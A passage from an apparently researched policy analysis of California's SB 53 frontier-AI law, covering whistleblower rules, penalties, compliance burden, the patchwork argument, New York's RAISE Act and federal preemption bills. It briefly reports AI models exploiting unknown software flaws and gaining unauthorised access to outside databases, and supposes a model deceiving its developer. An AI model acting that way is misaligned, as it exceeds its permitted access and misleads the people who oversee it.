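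The Working Group had identified the weakness in this argument. A company might violate its own safety policy when releasing a model without breaking the law, and an employee who reported it might have no protection. SB 53 partly fixes this by letting covered employees report a serious danger even if it is legal, and recover attorney's fees if they win a retaliation case. The statute confirms that other employees keep their general right to report violations of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting a missing framework, but has no protection under SB 53 when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

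The coalition was right that "specific and substantial danger" requires judgment, but the phrase narrowed the bill. The July version had required only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk.

### Penalties and the right to cure

The coalition described the September bill as imposing "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". The $1 million is the maximum, and a late document is unlikely to result in a fine close to that amount.

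Even so, the coalition had grounds for complaint, because the final text is harsher on minor mistakes than the July amendments were. The July amendments set three tiers of fines. An unknowing violation that put nobody at material risk carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a first-time violator could avoid the fine by fixing the problem within 30 days of notice. The next tier went up to $100,000. A knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe could cost $1 million the first time and $10 million after that.

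Wiener replaced the tiered penalties with a single limit of $1 million and dropped the right to cure. This cut the maximum penalty for the worst repeat offence from $10 million to $1 million, but raised the maximum for an innocent filing error from $10,000 to $1 million. The committee included only the reduction in its list of concessions to the opposition.

The coalition's own proposal would have given developers at least 60 days to cure violations in general, which would have weakened the incident rules. A developer could have missed the 15-day deadline, waited for the Attorney General to notice, and then had two more months to report without penalty. The 30-day version avoided most of this problem by applying only to a first, unknowing, low-risk violation. It would have addressed the complaint about paperwork without weakening enforcement much, and the committee's analysis does not explain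 why it was dropped.

### How heavy the burden is

Chamber of Progress claimed the bill would make developers plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario" and divert resources from demonstrable harms to hypothetical ones. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) printed this claim alongside the sponsors' description of the bill as "low-burden". Anthropic said in its letter of support that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches.

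Anthropic's claim is credible for safety frameworks and model cards, which these companies were already publishing. It is less informative about the new duties to report to Cal OES and reveals little about developers with weaker disclosure practices. Tran (2025) noted in *Governing Frontier AI* that the law also compels disclosure from companies such as xAI, which had drawn criticism for opaque safety testing. Compliance would add more work for these companies, and the bill was partly intended to make them do it. Chamber of Progress exaggerated the breadth of the planning, since the protocols concerned catastrophic risks, not every misuse.

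Neither side measured the cost of compliance. In their letters, Chamber of Progress, BSA and CTA gave no dollar figure for complying with SB 53, although CTA quoted a CalChamber estimate of up to $1 billion for SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work. The official estimates in the Senate analysis cover the government's expenses. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff. Those figures appear to predate the decision to send incident reports to Cal OES.

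Events have weakened the other half of Chamber of Progress's claim, which listed a model's evasion of human control among the "highly abstract risks" in the bill. Ziosi and colleagues write that risks once thought hypothetical are now documented, and cite models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents were not catastrophes under the law's definition, but they make it easier to justify preparing for one.

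Tran lists OpenAI among the companies that lobbied against the bill in 2025, but in August 2026 the company said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This suggests that one large developer can tolerate the law's present duties, though it can also absorb costs that a smaller rival cannot.

In September, amid alarm over the break-ins, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

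The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports and Cal OES's summary of incidents are both due on 1 January 2027. SB 53 does not require any agency to measure what compliance costs the companies.

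## Innovation, conflicting state rules and the call for one federal standard

Several groups argued that SB 53 would drive AI development away. Chamber of Progress warned that developers might leave California or the country. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) wrote that the bill risked stifling frontier models in the state "even as those models continue to be developed elsewhere". The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) said the bill's third-party audits would "drive innovation out of California", but Wiener dropped the audits about three weeks later.

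### Whether leaving California would help

Moving out of California would not free a developer from most of SB 53, because the law applies to companies based on their computing and revenue, not their location. A developer that moved its headquarters to Texas but kept selling to Californians would probably still have to publish a framework and report incidents. The whistleblower rules are the most likely exception, because state labour law mainly protects people who work in the state. A company with no business in California could argue that the state has no power over it, but giving up its California customers would cost far more than moving an office.

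The industry's case for federal action also weakens its claim that developers will relocate. In June 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than a hundred other associations told Senate leaders that one state's AI rules affect products in every other state, because companies want to sell a single national product that complies everywhere. If so, a developer gains little by moving to a state with fewer rules.

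It is unclear whether any developer has moved, or withheld a model from Californians, because of SB 53. TechNet cited no such case in its 2026 statements on federal legislation, though an example would have helped its argument. The growth of California's AI companies since 2025 doesn't settle the question either, since nobody can observe how fast they would have grown without the law. CTA warned that SB 53 would probably lower California's place in its own ranking of innovation-friendly states, but a lower place would mostly reflect CTA's opinion of the law.

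### The patchwork argument

The complaint about a "patchwork" of state rules is stronger, because it applies even to companies that stay in California. A developer that sells nationwide has to follow every state's law. CTA argued that a technology of such national importance "should be a federal issue" and pointed to a second bill on AI models that was on its way to New York's governor. BSA called a single national law the most effective approach, but accepted that states were taking the lead on AI as they had on consumer privacy.

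The day after Newsom signed SB 53, the American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, warned in *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) that "a patchwork of 50-state compliance regimes" would hurt "Little Tech", its name for startups and entrepreneurs. But startups are the least exposed to this law. Few can afford to train a frontier model, and those that can are exempt from the law's heaviest duties while their revenue stays below its threshold.

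The coalition relied less on this argument in Sacramento. The published extracts of its two letters on SB 53 are about the bill's text, not federal law. CCIA argued separately against a patchwork of state rules in October 2025, when it compared SB 53 with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and warned of "a medley of compliance burdens".

### California and New York compared

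New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet acted on it when CCIA wrote. Under the two texts as they then stood, a developer would have had 15 days to report a serious incident to California and 72 hours to report it to New York. The maximum fine for failing to report was $1 million in California, compared with $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat in New York.

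CCIA also called New York's threshold for severe harm "more stringent" because it was set at 100 deaths or serious injuries, while California's was set at more than 50. But a higher threshold is less strict for developers, since fewer events reach it.

The bills' different safeguard requirements mattered more than any of these figures. The New York bill required developers to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm before releasing a model, and CCIA objected that it gave no criteria for an adequate safeguard. SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own safeguards and requires it to follow them, so a company could have complied fully with California's law and still violated New York's.

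Most of these differences have since disappeared. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced its text. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the text printed in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, much of it matches SB 53 word for word.

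| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of severe harm | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Test for a large developer | Computing and revenue over $500 million | Computing | Computing and revenue over $500 million |
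| Safeguards before release | Developer sets its own | Must prevent unreasonable risk | Developer sets its own |

Suppose that in February 2027 a large developer finds that its model has deceived it in a way that counts as an incident under both laws. It must report to New York within 72 hours of having good grounds to believe this, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states require the same information, so the developer can send both agencies the same text on the third day. Complying with both laws is easy, but any company operating in both states must meet New York's deadline and so loses the extra 12 days that California allows. New York's law also settles a question that BSA had raised about SB 53, because the 72 hours start once the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't confirmed it.

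Unlike California, New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it files a statement identifying its major owners, renews it every two years and pays a share of the regulator's costs. New York's text requires frameworks to describe the developer's practices "in detail". Wiener removed similar words from SB 53 after the coalition complained about them, so a company that publishes one framework for both states loses some of the benefit of that change.

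The two laws could also diverge again. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, a power California gave no agency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Law firms disagree about how much the amendment helps. Wiley calls the result "another unique state standard", while Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, expects it to ease some of the difficulty of complying in several states. Hochul answered the patchwork complaint by saying that New York had built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

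The comparison supports a narrower claim than CCIA's. States can adopt conflicting rules for frontier AI, and New York nearly did in 2025. But its legislators removed most of the conflict without Congress by copying California's law, including the amendments that the trade groups had won there. Under New York's law, as under California's, a developer need not report the theft of model weights unless someone is hurt.

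### What SB 53 does about overlapping rules

One of SB 53's two provisions against overlapping rules overrides recent local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This spares companies from differing city and county rules within California but does not affect rules in other states.

SB 53 allows Cal OES to adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's incident reporting. The federal standard must be at least roughly as strict as California's and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require any report to California. A developer that tells Cal OES it will use the federal standard can comply with California's reporting rule by following that standard. If it violates the federal standard, it also violates SB 53. New York's law has a similar clause but requires the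 developer to send the state copies of its federal reports.

This could spare a company from reporting the same incident under several sets of rules, but California would still require frameworks and transparency reports from developers. It is unclear whether Cal OES has designated anything, but by the end of November 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI incidents for the agency to designate.

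In response to the patchwork argument, Anthropic said that it too would prefer a federal law, but it supported SB 53 because it did not think California should wait for one.

### From a moratorium to a federal ceiling

Calls for a "national standard" can refer to three policies that would affect SB 53 very differently. A moratorium would stop states from enforcing their AI rules while Congress decides what to do. A federal ceiling would replace state rules with national ones that states may not exceed. A federal floor would set national minimums and let states require more, so it is the only one of the three under which SB 53 could stay fully in force.

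In a June 2025 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed a proposed moratorium in Congress that would bar states and cities from enforcing AI-specific rules for ten years, during which Congress could adopt national rules "as necessary". The signatories proposed no safety duties in the meantime. They argued that small businesses would suffer most from a patchwork of state rules, citing a survey in which a quarter of small business owners said legal or compliance worries kept them from using AI. That finding concerns businesses that use AI, and SB 53 places no duties on them.

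Of the nine groups that opposed SB 53, only the Los Angeles business federation, BizFed, is among the signatories. CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress did not sign, though this does not show that they opposed a moratorium. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium from a budget bill.

The White House then turned to an executive order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be "prime targets". In March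 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the request's urgency and warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

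Much of the draft resembled SB 53. It used the same $500 million revenue threshold, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk and a similar published framework, but its fines could reach $1 million a day. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California and New York, and the bill Illinois legislators had just passed, would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override those laws. That is hard to reconcile with the document, and Roll Call found no distinction in the draft between federalising a state law and preempting it.

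Safety advocates objected mainly to the preemption. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law.

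Trade groups were friendlier. NetChoice, another technology association, praised the draft for creating a federal standard. TechNet did not endorse the draft, but said it should advance the conversation about national rules and avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation".

### Federal rules stricter than California's

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would override state law only on the subjects it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and independent verification, and incident reporting. This change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the June draft, according to a release from Trahan's office that Capitol Releases reproduced.

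The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office still named SB 53, along with the RAISE Act and the Illinois measure, as the kind of law the clause targeted. The summary described a ban on "new substantive obligations" but did not explain how that would apply to a California law already in force. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably have survived, because they seem to fall outside the three subjects.

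A company that wanted lighter rules would have had little reason to prefer this bill to SB 53:

- **Audits.** Large developers would need an independent compliance audit every year. The largest would also have to retain a federally licensed organisation with access to unredacted records.
- **Incidents.** The summary lists theft of model weights and loss of control as reportable, without SB 53's condition that someone die or be injured.
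- **Penalties.** Most fines could reach $1 million per violation *per day*.
- **Power to stop a model.** The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act would give the industry one set of national rules on these subjects, but with heavier duties than those BSA, CTA and the coalition had opposed in California.

The federal bill would also not fix the coalition's best-supported complaint about SB 53. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. According to its summary, regulators could raise that threshold by rule, but the summary doesn't mention lowering it. Capable models trained with less computing would therefore stay outside the bill until Congress changed it.

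TechNet again stopped short of endorsing the June draft, calling it "a constructive starting point". It said that America needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks and promised to keep working with the sponsors. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill, but that does not show that CCIA opposed it.

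A separate Senate proposal would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a requirement that developers design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell which parts of SB 53 would survive.

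### The turn to a federal floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. It replaces the ceiling with what she calls "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws that protect the public more than the federal bill does. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first, so its sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

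A federal standard that set only a minimum would give the trade groups less than they want. California and New York could still add different duties, and the groups object to that patchwork of state rules.

CCIA has continued to argue for a single rulebook. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it does not isolate the cost of SB 53 or the savings from replacing it.

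TechNet and CCIA have both asked for national rules without accepting SB 53's content as the standard. TechNet did not specify in its two statements which duties a federal law should contain. CCIA wrote after the signing that SB 53 still raised "major concerns" about innovation and safety. CalChamber's and Chamber of Progress's positions on the 2026 drafts are less clear, but both opposed much of the same content when it was proposed as state law in 2025. In their letters, the groups objected to SB 53's thresholds, reports and penalties as well as to differences between states, and those objections to its content would apply equally to a federal law with the same provisions.
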